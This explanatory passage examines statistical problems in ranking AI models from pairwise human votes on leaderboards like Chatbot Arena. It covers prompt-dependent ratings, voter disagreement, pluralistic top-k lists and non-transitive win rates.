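The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model one rating, whatever the user asks. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let the rating vary with the prompt. They start with a basic rating for each AI model and add an adjustment for each tag the prompt has, out of ten tags such as code, mathematics and creativity. They fitted this to the 140,000 Arena votes released in 2025, excluding ties, for ten well-known AI models. They then calculated intervals for the gaps between AI models on each kind of prompt and turned these into ranges of ranks. The table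 shows each AI model's estimated rank among the ten, with its 95% range, for prompts with only one tag.

| AI model | Code | Creativity | Problem solving | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1–1) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (1–10) | 8 (2–10) |

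Some differences are too large to be luck. Grok 4 is first for very specific requests and no better than sixth for problem solving, while Qwen-Max is near the top for code and no better than sixth for very specific requests. But most of the ranges are wide, and in nine of the ten categories, between two and eight of the ten AI models could be first.

Prompts usually have several tags, so the estimate for a prompt tagged only "specificity" relies on the assumption that the adjustments for different tags add up. The method also treats each vote in a conversation as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

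A smaller analysis of 55,000 older votes let the ratings of five AI models depend on the prompt's length. The rank ranges were narrow for short prompts and wider for longer ones. For extremely long prompts, every range covered all five places, because the estimated effects of length did not differ significantly between any two models.

### One rating for every voter

Voters differ, as prompts do. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) reports strong differences between groups of Arena votes sorted by language and task, and concludes that a single ranking is uninformative about individual votes. Predictions close to 50% don't establish this on their own, because even a perfect rating model would make them for two AI models 7 points apart. The better evidence is that a few separate rankings account for many more of the votes at a similar error rate. Arena's public data don't identify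 voters, so they can't show how much of the disagreement is between people and how much is one person's inconsistency.

Another leaderboard, HUMAINE, does record its voters' age, country, ethnic group and politics. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compares different groups' preferences among 15 of the AI models on HUMAINE. The smallest ethnic group there cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models. With so few votes, two groups that agree completely will often appear to prefer different models in a pair.

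A ranking based on average preferences can serve a large minority of voters badly. Suppose 60% of voters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. If ten AI models give short answers and five give long ones, every short-answer model will rank above every long-answer one, and the top ten will include no model that suits the 40%. This can happen even when the intervals are narrow and correct.

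In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) propose a different goal for the top k places. For any AI model left out, no more than a fraction of users, on the order of 1/k, should prefer it to every model included. In the example, that would move at least one long-answer model into the top ten. However, a place on such a list would no longer indicate average popularity, and the method needs more comparisons from each user than the two or three Arena typically gets.

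### Do AI models beat each other in circles?

If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, one rating per competitor can't describe the results. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles and also constrains the sizes of the leads, because the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that one rating per competitor can represent the win rates if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop.

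Breaking the rule can reverse a ranking even when there is no circle. In an example based on Xing's, each pair plays 100 games. A beats B 60–40 and C 60–40, while B beats C 88–12. A has beaten both opponents, but B has 128 wins to A's 120, so the fitted ratings put B 20 points ahead. With 10,000 games per pair and the same win rates, the 95% interval for B's lead would run from about 14 to 26 points. More data would narrow the interval further, even though the ratings wrongly favor B in its games against A.

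Xing tested this rule on human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that the win rates break it by more than chance would produce. This means that no set of ratings with a single number for each model fits the votes exactly, but it need not mean that any models beat each other in circles, as the example shows.

Circles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, can easily appear by chance in small samples. *Game Arena* (2026) reports 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and bluffing, among eight AI models. Random samples of 1,000 games contained two circles on average, while resamples of the full number of games contained 0.05 on average. The actual results contained none, and every ranking method tried on them produced the same order.

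Circles are more common when something other than an overall majority of voters decides. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes AI judges that sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on the same instruction, though these circles can cancel out over many instructions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as the voters, and finds at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. That search tried every combination of three measures and three AI models, so it was likely to find at least one.

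Allowing for leads that don't fit together hardly changes Arena's order. Bakshi and colleagues found that their correction for related AI models, described earlier, moved ratings in the log of 1.8 million votes by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and ranks by no more than three places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated AI models, which the correction barely affects. In the smaller 2025 release, a correction based on how similar the AI models' answers are moved some ratings by as much as 21 points, about three times the ±6.5 margin that LMArena published for the best-measured AI models in those votes. The largest shifts were for AI models whose answers were unlike those of the other models.
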